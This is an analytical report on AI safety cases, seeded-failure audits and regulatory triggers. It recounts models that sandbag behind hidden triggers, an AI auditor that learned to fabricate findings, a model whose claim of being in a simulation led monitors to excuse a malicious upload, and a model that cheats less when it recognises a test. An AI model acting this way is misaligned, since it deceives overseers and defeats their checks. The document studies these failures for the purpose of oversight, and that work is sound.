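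According to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent won 13% of the time, and running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. If the agents had succeeded independently, four of them would have had a 43% chance of including at least one winner. Many more than four should have done better, so the agents probably tended to make the same mistakes, or the pooling discarded some correct answers.

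In *AuditBench*, tools for reading a model's internals improved results on some models and worsened them on others, and the best tool needed no internal access. That tool used another AI model to write many pieces of text for the target to continue, which sometimes revealed information that the target withheld in conversation. When the investigating program had to write the text itself, it did not use the tool at all in two-thirds of its attempts. Access to the weights is therefore of limited value to an assessor who lacks the time or skill to use it.

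The detection rate also depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. On average, the program identified 51.3% of behaviours in the easiest group of models to audit, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It identified 22.2% in the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. These figures are generous in one respect, because the program was told there was something to find and could make ten guesses. But the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, and current models would very probably do better.

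Taylor and colleagues made their game harder by including benign models with odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, among those they gave the auditors. One of the underperforming models, Cedar, imitated a weaker model unless its instructions began with a secret password. Another, Oak, did badly only on hacking tasks, and only when the list of available tools had its usual four-space indentation. After 160 hours, the auditors declared Cedar "the only model that should be deployed".

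They caught Cedar in the second phase by training it on a single correct answer, which made its scores jump. In later experiments this method restored the full performance of every underperforming model, but it sometimes also improved models that were not underperforming. A developer could use it to remove hidden underperformance without finding out which models had it.

### Evidence that gets lost before the ruling

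The test by Treutlein and colleagues is the closest to what an assessor would do, because it used the settings of a real pre-release audit. Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's actual audits, had two hours to classify five models and got all five right. For each saboteur, he put the chance that it was trying to harm the company above 97%. Coin flips would have classified all five models correctly about 3% of the time.

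On its own, the automated auditor identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged almost all of the damning transcripts individually, including some in which a model said it intended to sabotage Anthropic, but it overlooked them among thousands of others when it wrote its summary. The average scores did not help, because the sound models in the test also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. Bowman succeeded by reading the most suspicious transcripts himself.

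Something similar happened to Taylor and colleagues' auditors. Detectors that read the models' internal activity correctly pointed to one of the underperforming models, but they also reacted to the sound models' odd habits, so the auditors did not rely on them. Because some evidence of the planted flaw existed before the decision in both games, an assessor should follow a seeded failure all the way to the ruling.

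### Safety performance indicators

Makers of self-driving cars can connect measurements like these to a safety case through safety performance indicators, which are required by UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an indicator as a metric and a threshold attached to a particular claim. If the metric breaches the threshold, the claim is false.

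Suppose a safety case claims that a car avoids pedestrians. One indicator in slides by Koopman (2021) is how often the car enters the buffer zone around a pedestrian. This is a leading indicator, which can give a warning before anyone gets hurt, whereas a count of collisions is a lagging one. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, note that UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone.

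Lagging indicators are slow to reveal rare events. Suppose a safety case allows one incident of a given type per 100 million kilometres. As Koopman and Kane point out, a single incident may be the one allowed, so engineers have to look at the whole fleet. If they set the threshold at four incidents in 100 million kilometres, an acceptable fleet has a 2% chance of reaching it by chance, but a fleet with twice the permitted rate has only a 14% chance of reaching it over the same distance.

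The alignment claim about the coding model is harder to measure, but it rests on smaller claims that indicators can measure well. One is that reviewers read 500 sessions a week. Another could be that they notice and report at least 80% of seeded failures. If they catch only 60%, that claim is false, which weakens the clean reviews the developer cites as evidence but does not show that the model has a hidden aim.

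A claim can also be false without breaching its indicator. Ratiu and colleagues therefore propose extra indicators that check the others. An accident would breach one of these if no lower-level indicator had given a warning. Anthropic's break-ins would have breached it, because audits before release had not indicated misalignment that severe.

A developer can still choose lenient thresholds for its indicators. UL, the organisation behind UL 4600, says the standard does not define pass/fail criteria for safety. A threshold should follow from how much overall risk is acceptable, but *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* found no risk target in Google DeepMind's case, so the reviewers had no number from which to derive lower-level requirements.

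### Safety cases that change with the evidence

Several researchers want indicators to update the safety case continuously. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) derives indicators from the safety case of an aircraft that taxis by itself, then uses the measurements to revise the aircraft's risk assessment. Lee and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for AI, building on earlier work that links safety claims to live metrics. The developer's software would update the case after each round of testing, an independent body would check it, and a registry would keep the approved versions so that auditors could trace what changed.

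This would suit the coding model, since its developer keeps retraining it. Each new version could prompt another round of seeded failures, and the alignment claim would lapse if the reviewers' catch rate fell below the threshold. It would also make Google DeepMind's statement that it may update its safety cases more specific. Stelling and colleagues ask for more detail on what would make an update necessary, and a breached indicator could be one such trigger.

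If software can automatically rewrite a claim to fit new data, it may respond to a breach by slightly weakening the claim, without anyone having to decide whether the model should stay in use. The record should therefore keep the original claim, its threshold and the breach, and only a person with authority over the model should be able to mark the breach as resolved.

### Are planted failures like real ones?

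Planted failures may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model, while real flaws may be more diffuse. Detection also depends on which flaw is planted. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), researchers planted biases in clinical models and had an AI agent look for them. The agent found racial bias most often and age bias least often. When it could only talk to a model, the agent's success had a correlation of 0.79 with how often the model put its bias into words.

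Sometimes a model barely shows the failure that was seeded in it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 *AuditBench* models against criteria set in advance. A model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an unaltered model did. Only 7 of the 13 passed. An auditor who finds nothing in one of the other six may not have missed much, so an assessor should confirm that a model shows the seeded failure before counting it as missed.

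Planted flaws can also be harder to find than flaws that develop on their own. Taylor and colleagues directly trained their models to underperform, so the models did not need to reason about it in writing. A model that learned to underperform on its own might write down its plan, where auditors could read it.

Anthropic's experience suggests the worry about natural flaws is justified. Its audit identified all three saboteurs in the published trial, but its audits before release did not reveal how recklessly some of its models would act in the security tests. The company had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. Passing a seeded test is therefore only moderate evidence that a developer would notice a natural failure. Failing one is stronger evidence that it would not, because reviewers who miss an overt saboteur are unlikely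 to catch a careful one.

Assessors can narrow the gap by reusing real misbehaviour. Anthropic replayed its incidents to several monitors. Its new monitors that can block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably, but those that review a model's reasoning afterwards missed the worst incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The model had written that it was in a simulation, and the monitors treated this as true. According to Hall and Thompson, METR found a similar problem when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in, because the AI model reviewing the agents' transcripts often adopted the agents' point of view. Assessors should therefore include a plausible excuse in some seeded failures.

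A model may also recognise that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a line in the prompt mentioned a benchmark of agent behaviour. Such recognition would spoil a test that needs a live model to misbehave, but not a test with edited logs, because the model has already finished its work and the assessor is testing the people and programs that read the logs.

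Reviewers can also recognise an exercise. To check for this, the assessor could tell them afterwards that some sessions were fake and ask them to pick those out. If they do much better than chance among the sessions they had not reported, the fakes were probably unrealistic and the measured catch rate may be too high.

A developer can also tune its detectors to the test. Anthropic acknowledges that it used the Marks game both to develop its auditing agents and to measure them, which may have inflated their scores. In a more extreme case, described in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) rewarded an AI auditor for alarming findings or for naming a planted behaviour, and it learned to fabricate the findings or to state conclusions it had not established. They had to change the reward, and they needed to include models with nothing planted in them to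 keep false accusations rare.

The assessor can make tuning less useful by choosing the seeded failures without the developer's help, keeping some types secret and replacing those that the developer has seen. Reporting the catch rates for old and new types separately is also worthwhile. If reviewers catch 95% of the failures they have seen before and 50% of new ones, the lower figure is a better guide to how they would handle a hidden aim that nobody has thought of.

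## Why do developers write weak defeaters, and which rules would change that?

Planting failures can reveal that a defeater is weak, but it doesn't encourage the developer to write a stronger one, and a developer that mainly wants approval has a reason to leave it weak.

### A defeater just strong enough

How weak a defeater can such a developer get away with? In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) answer a similar question about a prosecutor and a judge. The judge believes 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He may choose what to investigate but must report the result honestly. If his investigation always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30% of defendants. His best choice is an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and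 three in seven innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60%, even though she knows why he designed it that way.

The developer of the coding model faces a choice like the prosecutor's. The developer and the assessor agree that the model has a 70% chance of being safe. The assessor will approve it only if that chance is at least 90% after a trial in which the defeater does not trip. In this example, the defeater never trips on a safe model. Of 1,000 models like this one, 700 are safe and 300 are not, so a perfect defeater would lead to 700 approvals. But the assessor would also approve a group of 778 that included 78 unsafe models, since 90% of the group would be safe. To get the most approvals, the developer would therefore choose a defeater that trips on only 222 of the 300 unsafe models, or about 74%, and lets the other 78 pass.

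In general, if p is the initial chance that the model is unsafe and d is the largest doubt the assessor will accept, the weakest defeater that wins approval has

T = (p − d) / (p(1 − d))

where T is again the chance that the defeater trips if the claim is false. Here that is 0.2 / 0.27, or 0.74.

The assessor makes no mistake in this example, yet the approvals do no net good. If 90% is the break-even point, approving an unsafe model does nine times as much harm as approving a safe one does good. The harm from 78 unsafe models then cancels the benefit of 700 safe ones, leaving the same net result as refusing them all.

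The table shows how the result changes with the rules, for 1,000 models. The false-trip rate in the fourth row is a guess.

| Situation | Safe models approved | Unsafe models approved | Unsafe share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defeater | 0 | 0 | – |
| Developer chooses, and the assessor can check T | 700 | 78 | 10% |
| Assessor demands a T of at least 0.95 | 700 | 15 | 2% |
| The same, but the defeater also trips on 20% of safe models | 560 | 15 | 3% |
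| Developer states 0.74, the truth is 0.05, and the assessor believes it | 700 | 285 | 29% |
| Assessor cannot check T and does not believe the developer | 0 | 0 | – |

A higher minimum works well, even with many false trips. The developer will aim for exactly 95%, because 715 approvals are still far better than none. But the assessor has to announce the minimum beforehand and keep to it. If a developer presents a 74% defeater that hasn't tripped in a year, the model has a 90% chance of being safe, and an assessor who decides case by case has no good reason to refuse approval.

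The last two rows matter more in practice because an assessor who has only the wording of a defeater does not know T, whereas Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the judge sees which investigation the prosecutor chose. A trusting assessor would approve 285 unsafe models. A wary one would expect the weakest possible defeater, learn nothing when it did not trigger, and approve no models, which is bad for the developer too. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the persuader never gains more without a binding commitment to the test and its result than with one, as long as the other side reasons correctly. A developer facing a wary assessor therefore has a selfish reason to allow seeded failures, which would let the assessor estimate T. It has no such reason if the assessor is trusting, or if the company approves its own models.

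Real assessors are usually somewhere in between. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* extends the model to reports that an interested party may have influenced, without the reader knowing whether this happened. Suppose the assessor thinks the ruling on the defeater has an 80% chance of being honest, and that otherwise the developer gets the defeater declared untripped whatever happens. Only an honest ruling can then find the defeater tripped, so T has to be at least 0.74 / 0.8, or about 0.93. If the chance of an honest ruling falls below 74%, no wording is good enough to win approval.

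A developer that cares about safety or fears a fine may also still choose a weak defeater. If it loses half the value of an approval for each unsafe model approved, each of the 78 still brings a net gain, so it chooses the same defeater as before. It wants every unsafe model to trip the defeater only when the loss exceeds the value of approval. Small penalties may therefore have no effect on the wording.

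Probably no developer has done this calculation. The model shows the direction of developers' incentives, but many weak defeaters probably have more ordinary causes.

### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and interpret doubtful evidence in its favour. She proposed that engineers instead try to show how the system could cause harm.

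A recent disaster illustrated her argument. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft over the previous few years. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have been the best opportunity to catch the design flaws behind the fire. But the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the work as paperwork. When BAE Systems presented the case as finished, it had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified.

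Nobody had to intend harm for this to happen. A team that believes in its coding model would make the same mistake if it assumed the model was safe after a year of clean logs, as the Nimrod's engineers assumed the aircraft was safe after 30 years of flying. To write a defeater, the team must imagine being wrong about something it is sure of. It can easily think of crude failures, such as a model disabling its monitor, and can sincerely promise to withdraw its claim if one occurs because it doesn't expect that to happen.

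Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that merely confirm what a company already believes. They warn that AI safety cases could become paper safety too, because these cases concentrate on the decision to deploy. A team that writes its defeaters in the last week before release knows which results it already has, and it has little time to find any that would weaken its safety case.

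Haddon-Cave also proposed calling safety cases "risk cases", to make people more sceptical. Feakins and colleagues note that the British Ministry of Defence considered this and rejected it. The name would have been easy to change, but changing it would not have affected who wrote the case or what they had to gain. Leveson's remedy is more substantial, because a team whose job is to find failures succeeds when it writes a defeater that could be triggered.

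### When declaring a threshold met is expensive

Bias also affects rulings, and a financial incentive adds to it. Anthropic gave this incentive as one reason for rewriting its policy in February 2026. According to Williams and Freund, the company argued that its old policy created perverse incentives. Reaching a higher threshold would have required very costly safeguards, or even a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare one met, which could have misled outsiders about the risk. Companies rarely concede this about their own rules, and the same incentive applies to every developer that rules on its own triggers.

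Suppose that honestly ruling that a threshold has been met would cost a developer $200 million in delays. Falsely ruling that it hasn't been met carries a 10% chance of discovery, which would cost $500 million in penalties and lost trust. The false ruling then has an expected cost of $50 million, which is $150 million less than the honest one. The honest ruling would become cheaper if a regulator raised penalties until discovery cost more than $2 billion, if an auditor raised the chance of discovery above 40%, or if the developer cut the cost of the delays below $50 million.

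Anthropic cut the consequence, which may have made its November ruling easier but also made the ruling matter less. A better compromise would start with a mild, automatic consequence, such as a two-week suspension and an outside investigation, and add harsher measures only if the investigation confirms the problem. The prospect of harsher measures would still tempt the developer to influence the investigation, so someone else should run it.

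Anthropic did not, as a general rule, take the other route of making discovery more likely. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic says broader outside review is not feasible yet because no well-established organisations exist to do it. They reply that Anthropic could help create such organisations by promising to use them. METR's later work on the company's pace of research suggests they were right, since a few capable people with access to internal data can learn a great deal in under three months.

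### Trials that changed their outcomes

Medical researchers have long chosen their own tests and reported their own results. If a trial measures 20 independent outcomes, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant at the usual 5% level even if the drug does nothing, and a researcher who can choose the outcome afterwards can report that one. To prevent this, medical journals require researchers to register a trial and name its outcomes before they enrol the first patient. Kamenica and Gentzkow use this rule as an especially clear example of a binding commitment, because departing from the registered design makes a study invalid.

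The COMPare project, led by the Oxford doctor Ben Goldacre, checked whether the commitment was kept in practice. For every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015, the team compared the reported outcomes with those the researchers had specified in advance (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, *COMPare*, 2019). Of 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies serious enough for the team to send the journal a correction letter. On average, the trials correctly reported 76% of their main outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones, and each included about five new outcomes that were undeclared additions.

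The five journals published only 23 of the 58 letters, with a median delay of 99 days, although all five had endorsed a standard that requires researchers to declare such changes. Editors at one of the journals, *Annals of Internal Medicine*, disputed the project's method. Some of the switches may have been harmless, and COMPare did not try to show that the trials' conclusions about their treatments were wrong.

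The record suggests that AI developers need to publish defeaters in advance, but that doing so achieves little unless someone later compares the promise with what happened. The comparison took outsiders a lot of work, and they could do it only because the original wording was on file. If a developer rewrites a threshold without a change log, outsiders can't make that comparison. COMPare also shows that a body can endorse a rule and then not enforce it when one of its own contributors breaks it.

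### Pandemic bonds

The World Bank's pandemic bonds avoided these faults and failed in another way. In 2017 the bank sold investors $320 million of bonds. If a disease outbreak met certain conditions, the investors would lose some or all of their money, which would go to poor countries to fight the outbreak. The conditions were public and stated in precise numbers, and an independent company, AIR Worldwide, calculated whether an outbreak had met them.

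For Ebola, the conditions included at least 250 deaths, at least 20 of them in a second country. The outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in August 2018 killed more than 2,200 people. Only a handful died across the border in Uganda, so the bonds paid nothing, although a separate cash fund sent some money. Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, argued in *Pandemic bonds* (2019) that the bank had designed the bonds to fail.

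The bonds did pay out for Covid-19, but late. The conditions required 12 weeks to pass from the start of the outbreak, enough deaths in poorer countries, and continued growth in cases. AIR Worldwide found that the outbreak had met them on 31 March 2020, by which time the World Health Organization had counted more than 36,000 deaths. The bonds then paid about $196 million, which the bank divided among 64 countries.

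The conditions were narrow because investors would have demanded more interest to cover smaller outbreaks or accept triggers that were easier to meet. A developer makes the same trade when it narrows a defeater to avoid false alarms. Having an outsider judge honestly whether the conditions are met does not fix a defeater that is too narrow. If the coding model's developer promised to withdraw its claim only after the model had sabotaged two separate products, an independent panel would have to rule that sabotaging one did not meet the condition.

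### Four remedies and what they cost

Each of these cases had some protection against a weak trigger and lacked another, so it makes sense to combine remedies. None is free.

An assessor could write some of the defeaters. This would give the developer less control over the choice of test, which is the source of the problem in the persuasion model. Suppose the developer and the assessor each write a defeater with a T of 0.5. If the two work independently, the chance that at least one trips on an unsafe model is 0.75, just above the 0.74 that approval required. But if each also trips on 10% of safe models, at least one trips on 19% of them, and a model that gets through both has only an 88% chance of being safe. That is well above the 81% for one defeater alone, but the false trips reduce the gain enough to prevent approval.

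Assessors are biased too, and may write defeaters that almost anything would trigger, because people will blame them much more readily for a disaster than for delaying a useful model. They also know the system less well than the developer does, so they may ask for evidence that nobody can collect. It seems sensible to let the developer object in writing to an assessor's defeater, and to have a third party settle the disagreement before testing begins.

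Another remedy is to allow changes to a defeater's wording only after notice, and to record the old text, the new text and the reason in a public log. This would make mistakes slower to correct. A developer that discovers a bad threshold in March may have to keep it until June, and if it trips on harmless models for three months, everyone will learn to ignore it. The rule would be less rigid if the developer could tighten a defeater immediately but had to wait 90 days to loosen it. The looser version would not apply to any model that the company had already begun to test. COMPare's experience suggests also requiring a named person to compare the versions, because the log won't deter anyone if nobody reads it.

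An outsider could also make the ruling. This raises r, the chance that an event that should count does count, and it would have been most useful in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, which was about how to read one requirement. However, an outside ruling takes time and exposes commercial secrets, and the public may have to take the result partly on trust, as METR's redacted evidence shows.

The outsider's independence depends heavily on who chooses and pays them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on pollution inspections in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central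 fund and had others recheck a sample of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. Emissions are easier to measure than a model's aims, so the effect might be smaller for AI, but the experiment is good evidence that an auditor chosen by the developer is a weak safeguard.

One possible rule for conditions that nobody can observe would count them as tripped until the developer names an observable sign. This would give the developer a strong reason to improve its wording, but applied strictly it would make alignment claims impossible, because a model may have a hidden aim that it never acts on, and no current method can rule that out. The milder rule in Assurance 2.0 is to record a residual doubt, but a developer could hide almost anything by labelling it that way.

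The two rules work better when each is applied to different cases. If the developer could have observed the condition but did not, because it kept no logs or its filters were switched off, the defeater should count as tripped. If nobody could have observed it, the developer should record a numerical residual doubt, and the assessor should subtract it. In the example with 700 safe models, a defeater that caught every observable failure would be enough for approval only if unobservable failures made up no more than 26% of the ways the model could be unsafe. At 15%, the remaining doubt would be 6%, and at 30% it would be 11%, which is too much. That share is difficult to estimate, but requiring the developer to write it down prevents the developer from treating it as zero.

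### What the EU Code of Practice requires

European rules come closest to requiring developers to state defeaters. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary guide that developers can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. A developer that signs it must send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model that poses systemic risk, by the time the model goes on the market. The report must justify why the risks are acceptable and list the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that justification would no longer hold. These conditions are, in effect, defeaters.

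Under the Code, if one of the listed conditions occurs, the developer must update its report and fully reassess the risks. If it finds them unacceptable, it must restrict or withdraw the model, or take other measures that make the risks acceptable before it goes on. It must also update the report when something undermines the validity of its tests, or when a serious incident or near miss involves a similar model. A developer would therefore have to update its report after discovering that its model recognises its tests, even if it had never listed that condition. A break-in at another company would arguably require an update too. These triggers are considerably broader than the clauses most developers have written for themselves.

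The Code is weak on the details of when a defeater is triggered. The developer decides whether there are "reasonable grounds" to believe that its justification has been "materially undermined", and it has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish the update. The Code requires risk tiers to be measurable, but not the conditions on the developer's list. It also doesn't require the developer to explain why it chose those conditions, how it would notice them or what share of the dangers they cover. A list of three narrow conditions would seem to satisfy the wording, but the AI Office could object because the Code also says that everyone should interpret it in light of its purpose.

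The AI Office is well placed to object. It receives the reports without redactions, except where national security law requires them, and each update must include a log of what changed and why. The most capable models generally need a new report every six months. Officials could run most of the wording checks described earlier on what they already receive. The public doesn't have enough information to do the same, because developers only have to publish a summary, and only where that is necessary to deal with the risks. Because the report is due when a model goes on the market, a coding model used only internally might never need one.

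The Next Web reports that since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their global turnover for breaking the Act. Whether that changes how developers word their defeaters depends on how the fine compares with the value of releasing a model on time. A large developer in a close race may be willing to pay 3%, but the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market, which would hurt the developer more.

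### Auditors in Illinois and Washington

American rules have focused on who checks developers. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 requiring large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes this as the first such requirement in any American state. An audit could do a lot about weak defeaters, or nothing, depending on what the auditor asks. An auditor who asks only whether a developer followed its own framework will pass a company that followed a useless trigger exactly, just as the pandemic bonds would have passed such an audit every year.

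Federal commitments are due sooner but are voluntary. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, on 31 January 2027, so the companies will hire their auditors before the standards are settled. They will also hire the auditors themselves, an arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat.

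Neither the Illinois duty nor the accord, as reported, includes a test of whether a defeater is any good, and nor does the EU Code. An official or auditor could probably apply one under all three. The simplest addition would be a column in the list that the Code already requires, stating who would see each condition, how likely they would be to see it, and how the developer knows.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds

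On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed rules for every leading developer. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that keeping people in control is a reason both to continue building AI and to limit how capable it becomes relative to people. The limits would loosen over time, and a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. OpenAI wants the same standards to apply to all developers so that cautious ones do not fall behind. This would remove one of the main excuses for loosening a threshold, that a rival has weaker rules.

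The company favours measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so a lower score is better. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

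Perplexity is precise, so a limit on it would leave less room for argument than a phrase such as "dramatic acceleration". But Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the score is hard to compare between companies and misses the gains a model makes by reasoning at length. A model could therefore become much more capable without crossing the limit. OpenAI's published scores also come from its own internal code, so outsiders, who do not have that code, cannot repeat the measurement. Perplexity also does not measure what a model is trying to do. Monitorability is closer to an alignment claim, but it would need a definition, which could be as loose as "credible evidence".

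In September, OpenAI had gone somewhat further on when such rules should apply. It argued that it and its competitors should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. A defeater in that documentation could stop a model before anyone had used it and before the company had a finished product to protect.

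According to Constantin, the November post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that did not. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary on the post, calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a fair description of limits that can loosen and have no stated starting point, but it is too harsh on the requirement to demonstrate safeguards. Under that requirement, a developer that could not demonstrate its safeguards would have to stay below the threshold. Doubt would therefore count against going ahead, provided that someone other than the developer decided what counted as a demonstration.
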